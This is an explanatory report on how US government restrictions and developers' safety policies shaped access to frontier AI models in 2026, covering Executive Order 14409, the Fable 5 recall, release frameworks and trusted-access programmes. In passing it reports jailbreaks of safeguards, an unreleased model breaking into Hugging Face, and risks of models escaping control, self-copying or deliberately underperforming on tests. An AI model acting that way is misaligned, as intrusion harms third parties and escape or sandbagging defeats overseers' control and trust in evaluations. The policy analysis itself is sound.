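# Is Government Secrecy or Caution About Superintelligence Slowing Public Access to Advanced AI?

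## The dispute and what would settle it

In June 2026 the US government restricted the newest models of two leading American AI developers. On 12 June it ordered Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In practice, this shut down both models for every customer, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Two weeks later OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that, at the government's request, only a small group of partners would get its new GPT-5.6 models for now. Quartz (2026) put the group at roughly 20.

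These are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Governments were not alone in holding them back. In April Anthropic had judged its Mythos model too dangerous for the public and given it to about 50 organisations. Nature's *Too dangerous to release* treats that decision as the possible start of an era of restricted AI. So people began to ask whether official secrecy, or caution about superintelligence (AI that far exceeds humans in nearly every intellectual task), is now keeping the best AI from the public. A model can be late because a government held it, but also because its maker was nervous, the testing wasn't finished, or the company lacked the chips to serve it to millions of people.

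### From training to release

A developer trains a model by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model predicts text and carries out tasks well. The result is a very large file that employees can start using immediately, so there is always a period when only they have access to the developer's best model.

A developer's safety framework is its published policy on dangerous abilities. It sets capability thresholds, which are levels of skill at tasks such as breaking into computers, above which the company must add safeguards before release. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship of its new series, on the Chromium and Firefox browsers. Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack on its own, and OpenAI placed it below the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber abilities.

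Engineers also add safeguards. They train the model to refuse certain requests, and they add safety classifiers, separate programs that screen requests or answers and block the dangerous ones. Red teams, testers who play the attacker, then look for jailbreaks, ways to get a model to answer what its safeguards should block. This work takes time and computing power. OpenAI used over 700,000 hours of computing on Nvidia's A100 chip, or its equivalent, for automated attacks alone, which is about 80 years on a single chip. Before Fable 5 launched, Anthropic had the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private firms and its own staff attack the safeguards for thousands of hours in total.

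A company can allow different levels of access to a model. It can keep the model for internal use, limit it to users whom the company or a government has vetted (trusted access), open it to anyone who signs up or pays (general availability), or publish the weights so that anyone can download the model and run it on their own machines. Only publishing the weights is irreversible. A company can switch off a model on its own servers, as Anthropic did in June, but it can't delete the copies other people have downloaded, and the classifiers on its servers don't apply to those copies.

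Graded release is not new. In February 2019 OpenAI released only a cut-down version of GPT-2, a model that could complete rudimentary sentences, because it feared misuse. It released the full version that November.

### What counts as delay

Access can be slowed in at least three ways. The public may get a model later, as with GPT-5.6; fewer people may get it, as with Mythos and its 50 organisations; or everyone may get it on time but with some functions blocked. Blocked functions are easy to overlook because release dates don't show them. Fable 5 was open to all customers from 9 June until the order of 12 June, and a table of release dates would record it as fully public for those days. But by Anthropic's own account, many users complained about how tight its safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity were.

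The delay caused by a restriction is the model's actual release date minus the date it would have come out without that restriction. The actual date is public, but often only a few people inside one company have a good idea of when the model would otherwise have come out.

The release of GPT-5.6 shows why it is hard to tell how much the government delayed public access. The limited preview began on 26 June, and by 8 July the administration had lifted its restrictions, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. If OpenAI would otherwise have opened the models to everyone on 26 June, the government delayed public access by about twelve days. But Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's human testers were to go on attacking the model for two more weeks before launch. If that testing had to happen anyway, the government's request caused no delay. However, OpenAI may have scheduled the extra two weeks because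 the preview gave it the time. OpenAI's announcement attributes the phased release to both the government's request and the company's own uncertainty about what the model could do in combination with other tools. A White House official told Axios that the administration had never given a "green light", since OpenAI needed no permission.

The effect of a recall on public access is easier to measure. Fable 5 was already on sale when the order arrived, so there is little doubt that customers would otherwise have kept access, and they lost it for as long as the hold lasted.

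The effect of a hold on public access is hardest to measure when the model doesn't exist yet. On 30 November Anthropic said that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security, though no incident had prompted the decision, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). The delay presumably pushes back the model's release, but nobody outside the company knew the planned date. It may also slow Anthropic's rivals. Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, describes the laboratories as constantly leapfrogging one another. If he is right, a hold on one company's model may reduce the pressure on the next company to hurry, and nobody will announce that second delay.

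### Four things that go by the name of secrecy

Complaints about "government secrecy" in this field refer to at least four different things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

**Classified tests.** Under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark to decide which models count as "covered frontier models" and so qualify for government review. A public list of what a model must be able to break would help attackers, but keeping it secret means outsiders can't check where the agency draws the line. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, contrasts this with the European Union, whose AI Office may also demand access to models, but under powers set out in a public statute.

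**Unpublished rules.** The order called for a voluntary framework for reviewing models. The White House finished it in August but did not release it, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported. In mid-October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed as unknown which models the framework covers and who may read it. This secrecy is harder to justify than keeping a test classified, because a developer can't follow a procedure it hasn't seen.

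The letter that shut down Fable 5 cited national security authorities and, by Anthropic's account, gave no specifics about the concern. The government did tell the company about a suspected jailbreak, but presented its evidence only orally.

Some people make a much larger claim, that a government or company already has an AI far beyond anything on the market and is concealing it. A weak version of this is true but unremarkable, since every developer has its next model for a while before the public does. The strong version needs separate evidence, because an unpublished rulebook shows that officials like to work in private, not what AI systems exist.

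### Two meanings of "super intelligence"

Since the autumn, it has become easier to mistake official documents for evidence of a secret superintelligence. In the technical sense, superintelligence is a system that nobody has yet shown to exist. But on 29 September President Trump signed an order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), that tells federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that, for now, the new term has the same statutory meaning as the old one. The statute covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals that humans set (Business Today, *'AI is like fake news'*), so read literally it includes spam filters.

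Offices have changed their names to include "Super Intelligence." The Commerce Department centre that tests AI models, called CAISI until this autumn, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. ExecutiveGov also mentions a Super Intelligence Security Center at the National Security Agency. This is an office for AI security, though its name could suggest that it guards an existing superintelligence.

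*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill in Congress from Sanders and Casar, uses "superintelligence" in something close to its technical sense. It defines the term as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. "Matches" sets a lower bar than most researchers would. Readers of a 2026 document on the subject have to check who wrote it to know what the word means.

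### The case against the gate

David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, warned in June that restricting the best American models abandons the pro-innovation strategy the president had announced a year earlier. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, said, "This is how you crash the U.S. AI market." Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* reports both remarks. OpenAI complied but objected that this kind of process keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including the defenders who find and patch software vulnerabilities.

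Supporters of restrictions can concede the lost benefits and answer that safety matters more, so the stronger objection is that the restrictions don't improve safety. Anthropic reviewed the demonstration it believed had prompted the June order and found that it identified a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. If that is right, the order deprived customers of a useful product without hindering attackers. The same reasoning applies abroad, because an American order doesn't bind a Chinese laboratory that publishes its weights. However, Anthropic was defending its own product, and the government has not published its side.

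The other part of the case concerns who gets access. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that the companies that have read the unpublished framework are the big ones, while open-source developers were mostly left out. RUSI adds that a place on the list of trusted partners may be worth money in itself, and that users outside the United States now know they can lose access to a frontier model overnight.

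### The case for it

Vasilios Mavroudis, who studies AI safety at the Alan Turing Institute in London, gives the basic reason for waiting in Nature: a tool that finds security holes helps attackers as much as defenders, and if everyone receives it on the same day, attackers may use it first. Anthropic said in April that Mythos had found vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser. On this view, delaying release by some weeks gives defenders time to fix them. Releasing too early is also harder to correct than waiting too long. A company that waits can still release the model next month, but it may not be able to undo the effects of an early release, and it can't withdraw a model once the weights are open.

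Others worry more about the AI itself than about the people who use it. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They argue that humans could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system, one that pursues its makers' goals, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar go furthest, with a bill that would ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has its rules in place, and punish violations with up to 20 years in prison. The bill is in committee in both chambers, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

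The fear of public misuse and the fear of losing control of a model call for different remedies, but the public argument tends to blur them. Keeping a model from the public helps limit public misuse, but it does very little about a model that escapes its developer's control during training or testing, because that can happen before anyone outside has access. Someone who worries mainly about loss of control should want limits on training and internal use, and may care little about the launch date.

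### Blocking under public rules

A third group accepts that government should be able to stop a release but objects to how it did so in June. Anthropic is the most prominent member. In its statement on the shutdown, it endorsed a power to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and complained that the order was none of these. Two days before the order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed regulating frontier models as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft, with compulsory technical testing. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) quotes a passage in which he wrote that a model that failed to meet high safety standards should have its release blocked or reversed.

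By November the idea had become a draft bill, which Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises. Under the bill, the government could block a model only over a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would first have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. If Anthropic's account of the June jailbreak is accurate, that order would probably not survive such a test.

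OpenAI's proposal, published eight days before Amodei's essay in June, is milder. Its outside evaluator cannot block a deployment, which the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) treats as the main difference between the two companies. Investors care more about having detailed rules than about what those details are. Mark Pincus, who holds stakes in both firms, told Axios that he supports clear regulation but that "it's hard to build when there's a moving target." An objection comes from Siméon Campos, an AI startup founder, who expects laboratories to game whatever benchmarks the rules rely on. Public criteria are easier to game than classified ones, so some of the secrecy that this group dislikes may be useful. Tam notes in *United States* that no federal bill of this kind had become law by the end of November.

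The camps overlap more than their public arguments suggest. Anthropic withheld Mythos in April and protested the withdrawal of Fable in June. OpenAI objected to a government gate in June and asked for limits on superintelligence in November. A company can consistently support some restrictions and oppose others if it thinks only some models are dangerous, so much of the dispute is a question of fact about particular models.

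### What the evidence can settle

Much of the dispute would go away if everyone knew when a withheld model would otherwise have been released, and how much it improves an attacker's chances over the tools he already had (its "uplift"). Establishing both would take more than one kind of evidence.

Developers' written policies show which dangers commit a company to holding back a model, but not whether a particular model was held back for that reason, and a company can rewrite its policy. Government documents show the government's formal powers, which are a misleading guide to its influence here. Executive Order 14409 disclaims any mandatory licensing of new models, yet within a month of its signing two companies had restricted theirs at the government's behest. Case histories are better evidence of causes because they include letters, dates and stated reasons, but there are only a few cases,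 and the stated reasons come from interested parties.

Release dates show how far the public lags behind insiders, but not whether the lag comes from a government hold or a shortage of chips.

Evidence about the danger itself comes from tests and incidents. Tests can compare a withheld model with one already on sale, which is the most important comparison for uplift. But they are artificial. RUSI notes that the laboratories themselves describe many of their evaluations as harmless stand-ins for real attacks, with results that depend on the software around the model. Incidents are real events, but a lack of serious ones is ambiguous. Baker Botts observes that nothing in the laboratories' recent incident reports involved a billion dollars of damage or widespread deaths. Critics of restrictions will take that as a sign that the fear was overblown, supporters will take it as a sign that the caution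 worked, and the record alone can't show which is right.

Some harms to users are likewise easier to see than others. Users complain about outages and refused requests, but there is no record of a patch that went unwritten because someone lacked access to the model. Researchers can at least use formal models of delay to weigh both sides together and calculate, for example, how likely a catastrophe must be to justify a month's wait. They still have to supply the actual probability, which nobody has measured.

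## What developers' release policies say

Developers' release policies explain less than one might expect about who gets which model. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, the research group that introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, found that twelve AI companies had published safety frameworks by December 2025 and that nine of them had written down conditions under which they would halt a release. But when Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, its best-known decision of this kind, it was responding to a danger for which its policy sets no threshold. OpenAI has released models at both of the danger levels that its policy defines.

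### What the companies track

Anthropic issued five versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) between February and July 2026, and the table uses version 3.4, from July. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025. The company said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The rows for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI follow METR's comparison.

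| Company | Dangers it tracks | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Known and novel chemical or biological weapons; sabotage by AI with unintended goals; automated research | Safeguards and published risk analysis; delay only in two situations that depend on competitors |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself | At "High", safeguards before release; at "Critical", safeguards during development too |
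| Google DeepMind | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; manipulation; automated AI research; misalignment | Mitigations at each "Critical Capability Level"; conditions for halting release and development |
| Meta | Cyberattacks; chemical and biological weapons | An end to development if a model reaches the critical level and Meta can't reduce the risk |
| xAI | Malicious use, including cyber and mass-casualty weapons; loss of control | Conditions for halting release, but none for halting development |

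A threshold such as "helps a novice make a weapon" needs a baseline, because it has to mean more help than the novice could get elsewhere. OpenAI's High level for biology measures help against the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's baseline is a world without generative AI, and Anthropic suggests the best models of 2023 as the baseline for novel weapons. If the baseline is fixed in the past, a new model can cross the threshold even when a public model already gives the same help, and withholding the new model then protects very little. Meta instead asks whether its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. This comes closer to measuring the help a model adds, but it also means that a rival's careless release could lower the danger rating of Meta's next model.

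Anthropic's most demanding threshold concerns research. The company will consider it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress runs at double its normal rate, plausibly because of automation. Doubling the rate squares the yearly gain. For example, if developers normally use 3 times as much computing power each year and make their algorithms 3 times as efficient, the gain is 9-fold. Two years of such progress in one would make it 81-fold.

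None of Anthropic's four thresholds concerns cyberattacks, although METR counted cyber operations among the dangers that the 2025 version covered. So when the company withheld Mythos because of the model's skill at finding software vulnerabilities, it was using its general discretion to be cautious. Anthropic (2026) had spelled out that discretion on 2 April, in version 3.1 of the policy, explaining that it could pause development whenever it thought fit, "even if not required by the RSP".

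### From a test result to a release

OpenAI rates a capability High if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and Critical if it opens a new route with no ready precedent. In cybersecurity, the Critical threshold is roughly the ability to complete an attack on a well-defended system without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol did not manage this in its browser tests and stayed at High.

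Before testing, the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, approves a description of how the harm could happen and where the thresholds lie. Testers then try to draw out everything the model can do. In one test, a capture-the-flag exercise, the model must break into a deliberately weak system to retrieve hidden text. GPT-5 scored 27% on such an exercise in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). After that jump, OpenAI began to plan as though every new model could reach High. A score alone doesn't determine the rating, because experts also have to judge what it means for real attacks.

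If a model is rated High, OpenAI must secure it during development and must not deploy it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The advisory group recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership decides. So far, a High rating has placed conditions on release but has not prevented it. OpenAI warned in June 2025 that coming models might reach High for biology, and in July it released ChatGPT Agent with that rating. Blockchain News reported in *OpenAI Achieves High Cybersecurity Rating and Launches $10 Million API Credit Initiative* that OpenAI announced its first model rated High for cybersecurity in February 2026, together with a pilot of trusted access for security work.

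At the Critical level, OpenAI's duties begin during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. OpenAI reached this point in August 2026, when it concluded from test results and expert assessments that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber abilities in GPT-6 Astra. It tightened the isolation, network access and permissions of its research systems and paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also cites as a reason for these steps an incident in which another of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating and began releasing Astra within days, but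 reserved its full cyber abilities for a small group of testers.

### Where the promises loosened

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy was not to train or deploy any model without adequate safeguards. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, allowed the company to deploy a model only if the model fell well short of the danger thresholds or the company had already put the next level of safeguards in place.

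Anthropic dropped the rule because of what it calls a collective action problem. If one careful developer pauses while the others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models. The company concedes in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen", but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic now makes two narrower promises to delay, and both depend on competitors. If it has clear evidence that no rival will soon match its "highly capable" model, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every rival with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are as good as theirs. Neither promise applies in a close race with one careless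 competitor, because Anthropic has no lead and not every rival is safe. Anthropic gives this kind of race as its reason for rewriting the policy.

"Highly capable" here means past the research threshold, so neither promise applied for most of 2026. That may have changed. *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an article on the Swedish site Techkoll, reports that by 10 November Anthropic had changed the wording in its stock-market filing from "may imminently meet" that threshold to "has met" it. This is weak evidence because the article is AI-written and relies on another organisation's reading of the filing.

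The rewrite divided people who care about the same risks. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of these policies in 2023, argued for the change. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he describes one original aim as a "forcing function", meaning that a company that has said it can't safely train a model without certain safeguards has a reason to build them quickly. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, grants that this partly worked. Anthropic built stronger safeguards, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote their own frameworks. But he thinks Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on, and in a second post on the details he calls the new text a plan of action, not a set of commitments. The research organisation GovAI cautiously sides with Anthropic. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, its researchers prefer honesty about constraints to commitments that a company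 won't keep, though they worry that other developers will use the change as an excuse.

OpenAI had made a similar exception ten months earlier. It reserved the right to "adjust" its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protections, according to *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025). OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that the same update strengthened the requirements for what counts as sufficiently minimizing a risk. Even so, both companies can now treat a rival's launch as a reason to end a hold.

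### Whether the policies bind

Anthropic (2026) calls its policy voluntary, though California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow such a framework. A company that ignores its own published rule may therefore also be breaking the law. But the company chooses most of the content and can change it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, propose changes, and the board approves them. The company may publish a new version on the day it takes effect.

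Anthropic deals with Senate Bill 53 in compliance papers separate from its better-known policy, so a breach of that policy is not automatically a breach of what it has filed for the law. OpenAI also has a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, with risk tiers for cyber offence, mass-casualty weapons, manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no tracked category for loss of control. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI put related abilities, such as a model copying itself to other machines or deliberately doing badly on tests, on a list for further research.

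The wording makes enforcement harder still. In older kinds of safety engineering, people decide how much risk is acceptable before they analyse a system. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a goal that no single failure shall cause loss of life. An auditor can check a design against that goal, but "sufficiently minimize" and "a strong argument" are much harder to check against. Anthropic argues that the field moves too fast to fix the tests in advance. That is probably true, but it leaves the company to decide whether its own argument is strong. Anthropic commissions an outside review about once a year, but the reviewer checks only whether the company followed its procedures.

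### How trusted access works

As developers loosened their promises to pause, they became more selective about who could use their models' most dangerous abilities. In a trusted-access programme, an applicant such as a security firm or a laboratory states who it is and what it wants the model for, and the developer checks its identity and judges the purpose. Approved users get a version with some safeguards relaxed, and the vetting is meant to compensate for this. Anthropic outlined such a system in 2024 with two criteria, the partner's overall trustworthiness and the benefit of the intended use.

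Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose three tiers: anonymous use for modest educational models, registration and identity checks for stronger ones, and access to frontier models only for vetted organisations whose use the operator logs. The operator continues monitoring after approval and can slow an account down or cut it off if it sees misuse. It loses that control if the model's weights are released openly. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for less than $200 of computing.

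OpenAI has gone furthest with the idea. After the February pilot, it built GPT-5.4-Cyber for security work and GPT-Rosalind for biology, both for approved users. It also gave vetted defenders a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer guardrails so they could hunt for bugs, study malware and reverse-engineer attacks, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*. When it launched Astra in September, it said it would widen access and offer less restrictive cyber safeguards through a programme called Daybreak.

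Anthropic splits its product in a similar way. Fable 5 customers who ask about certain risky topics in security or biology get an answer from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, while approved organisations can use Mythos 5. By June the company had extended access to its restricted Mythos model to more than 200 companies and governments. But it was still working on a formal programme, with no announced date, and organisations had spent two months lobbying for access. These applicants have the same complaint as developers who can't read the White House's testing framework.

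Trusted access gives a hospital's security team that gets GPT-5.4-Cyber more than the public product would, but an independent researcher who can't get approval has less than he would have had under general availability. Whether the programme is a restriction or a relaxation depends on what the company would have done without it. If the company would have released the full model to everyone, the programme delays access for most people. If it would have kept the model to itself, the programme speeds up access for a few.

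Developers usually decide who gets access. Toh and Jain point out that this is fast but that no independent party verifies the decisions. Legal thresholds would carry more authority, but legislators and regulators are slow. Toh and Jain prefer an outside evaluation body, though it would need staff and its own access before it could approve anyone quickly.

### Which clauses can delay a release

Much of Anthropic's policy requires the company to produce documents that don't have to delay a release. The company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, not with each model. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August, staff use a chain of claims, such as that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, to support an overall judgment of the risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the argument is good enough. If it relies heavily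 on other companies' models being dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company, must also approve it, which may add some time. In some cases Anthropic must also ask outside reviewers for public comments within 30 days, but the policy doesn't require a release to wait for them.

OpenAI's High clause can delay a release only if the model is ready before its safeguards are. OpenAI prepares for every model to reach High, so it can build the safeguards during training, and the clause may then delay the release by only a few days or not at all. This would explain how OpenAI could launch ChatGPT Agent so soon after the warning about biology, though it might have launched the product even earlier without the policy. The Critical clause can cause longer delays, but they occur during training, where outsiders can hardly measure them.

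Fixed waiting periods are rare. On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* describes this as an experiment and says Amodei wants a law to extend the wait to between 60 and 90 days. A fixed wait leaves less room for discretion than a judgment about risk does. But this one limits Anthropic's internal use of the model, and it affects the public only indirectly, by slowing work on the next model.

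Anthropic also said that day that it had postponed some launches because its safeguards against misuse weren't strong enough. The pledge it abandoned in February would have required very similar delays. As with Mythos, the company held models back when no clause plainly forced it to, while OpenAI released models whose ratings triggered its strictest clauses. Most of the delay comes from executives' judgment at the time of each release, so removing the written policies would free few of the models now on hold. People who fear a dangerous release can't rely much on those policies either.

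The policies may still matter at an earlier stage, through the forcing function that Karnofsky describes. In its public roadmap, Anthropic aimed to build a system by 1 January 2027 that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the outside participants in its reward programme combined. Anthropic says in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it completed the work on 6 October. A company with good safeguards ready early can release sooner without taking more risk, so the policy may have shortened a delay in this case.

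### Safety language and market position

Restricting a model can be good business, so developers' stated reasons deserve some suspicion. Axios calls OpenAI and Anthropic kingmakers because they now help decide which security firms get the best tools, and notes that selective access lets them both control dangerous abilities and charge for them. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, accuses Anthropic's leaders of warning the public about uncontrollable systems while telling prospective investors that AI able to build itself is the company's competitive advantage. Techkoll, which reports the accusation, stresses that the claim about investors is Tegmark's own. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose on the news of its November delay, eleven days after its stock-market debut.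 Investors may have liked the caution, or they may have bought for other reasons.

The companies cite safety both for withholding some abilities, which criminals could use, and for continuing to build AI. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* quotes Amodei's argument for continuing, that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Both arguments are reasonable, but a company that can use either one can defend almost any decision about a release.

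Tegmark complains that Anthropic moves too fast, which doesn't support the idea that safety is a pretext for keeping products scarce. The clauses about competitors don't support it either, because they let a company release when its rivals do, and a company that wanted scarcity would be unlikely to give itself that permission. The clauses do protect the company's market position, but they do so by keeping caution from putting it behind its rivals. The charge of pretext fits trusted access better, because the developer picks its customers and outsiders can't see whom it refuses. OpenAI and Anthropic could answer much of that charge by publishing their admission criteria, how many applicants they reject, and why.

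## What the US government publishes and keeps secret

The White House has published the order that set up government review of frontier models, but not the procedure officials follow in those reviews. The order gives nobody the power to delay a release. Judging by what people familiar with the procedure have told reporters, it may well cause delays, but outsiders can't check this.

### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

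President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. Section 3 of the text published by the White House gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, 60 days to design a way to review powerful models.

Clause (a) requires the agencies to maintain a "classified benchmarking process" for the cyber abilities of AI models and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The NSA director decides which models cross it, after consulting other officials, and the agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate". Only cyber abilities count, so a model that was excellent at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking would not qualify.

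The NSA has to run its benchmark whether or not a company cooperates (Breaking Defense, 2026), but it can't test an unreleased model without a copy. De Mooy (2026) argues in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the government has no statutory authority to demand one unless it invokes the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence. So if a company doesn't cooperate, the NSA may only be able to test its model after release.

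Under the voluntary framework in clause (b), a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development counts as covered. The developer can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners.

The order's 30 days run before a model's release to partners, but news reports often got this wrong. Magnolia Tribune's *Trump signs an executive order to vet top AI models* (2026), for example, describes vetting for up to a month before public release. According to the law firm Skadden's analysis, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), the expected next step is this narrower release, "rather than immediate broad public release". The order doesn't limit how long the partner stage lasts, so if the government received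 a model on 1 March and partners received it on 31 March, the order would set no date for public release.

The same wording lets the developer set the schedule, because the window counts back from the date the developer plans to involve its partners. A company that needed those weeks for its own testing anyway would lose no time.

Under clause (c), nothing in section 3 authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. This protection for developers is limited because it applies only to that section. Elsewhere, the order preserves every power that agencies already have by law, and the government used one of them, export control, against Fable 5 ten days later. The order also creates no right enforceable in court against the United States, so a company that thinks the NSA has misjudged its model can't sue under it.

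Section 2, by contrast, directs CISA to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". A rural hospital could in principle get such a model before the public does.

### From 90 days to 30

Trump had planned to sign a nearly identical order on 21 May. According to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026), the White House had already invited AI executives to the ceremony but cancelled it after an overnight pressure campaign by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, David Sacks and others. Sacks reportedly dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted". Trump said he didn't want a "blocker" to America's lead over China.

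Earlier drafts had reportedly given the government 90 days with a model. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* calls the cut to 30 days the most significant change in the final version, and a compromise between the administration's national-security and anti-regulation factions. Lennett found the ban on licensing in both the May draft and the June order, so it was not part of that compromise. Some officials had earlier compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", though, referring to the agency that approves medicines.

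The cut shortened the possible wait before partners get a model by up to two months. It didn't affect the time between partner access and public release, which the order doesn't specify.

### The framework that only participants have seen

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* dates the agencies' deadline to 1 August. On 3 August the White House announced that it had met the deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* reported that officials would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would begin to use it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft.

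The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, so policymakers had expected to read the framework. But the order doesn't require publication, and an official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The next day the White House took companies through the text, and three people familiar with the discussions said there was no plan to publish it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*. The framework was still secret on 13 October, when Conner wrote about it, and seems to have stayed secret through November.

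Unnamed sources have disclosed some of the contents of the government's private AI rulebook. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks. A person familiar with the briefing told her that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Officials from several agencies would review the models. Companies should submit a model as close to launch-ready as possible. During the review, it would be kept in a high-security environment, where even the company's employees would have limited access.

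If these reports are right, the framework is more likely to delay releases than the order's text suggests. As written, the order could let the government's 30 days overlap with the company's own work. But if a company hands over a nearly finished model and its staff then can't use it freely, they can't do much red-teaming or build many safeguards during the review, so the review would mostly add to the schedule. There is no public record of any model going through the full 30 days under the framework, so such a delay may not have happened yet.

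### What outsiders cannot know

De Mooy, an AI governance consultant, asks what a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress could find out about the framework. They can't tell which models it covers, because it describes them only with the two undefined phrases. They also can't tell when the 30-day period starts, what would justify extending it or what happens when it ends. De Mooy wants release to be the default when the period ends, unless the government invokes a specific legal power and gives its reasons.

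They also don't know how officials choose the trusted partners. In early August, De Mooy counted roughly 100 organisations with approved access and found no published criteria for joining them. She calls this "industrial policy without accountability" and expects researchers and smaller firms to lose out because they have no standing to negotiate. Axios could not establish whether any foreign government would qualify, and Conner says it is an open question whether the framework allows any sharing of models with them.

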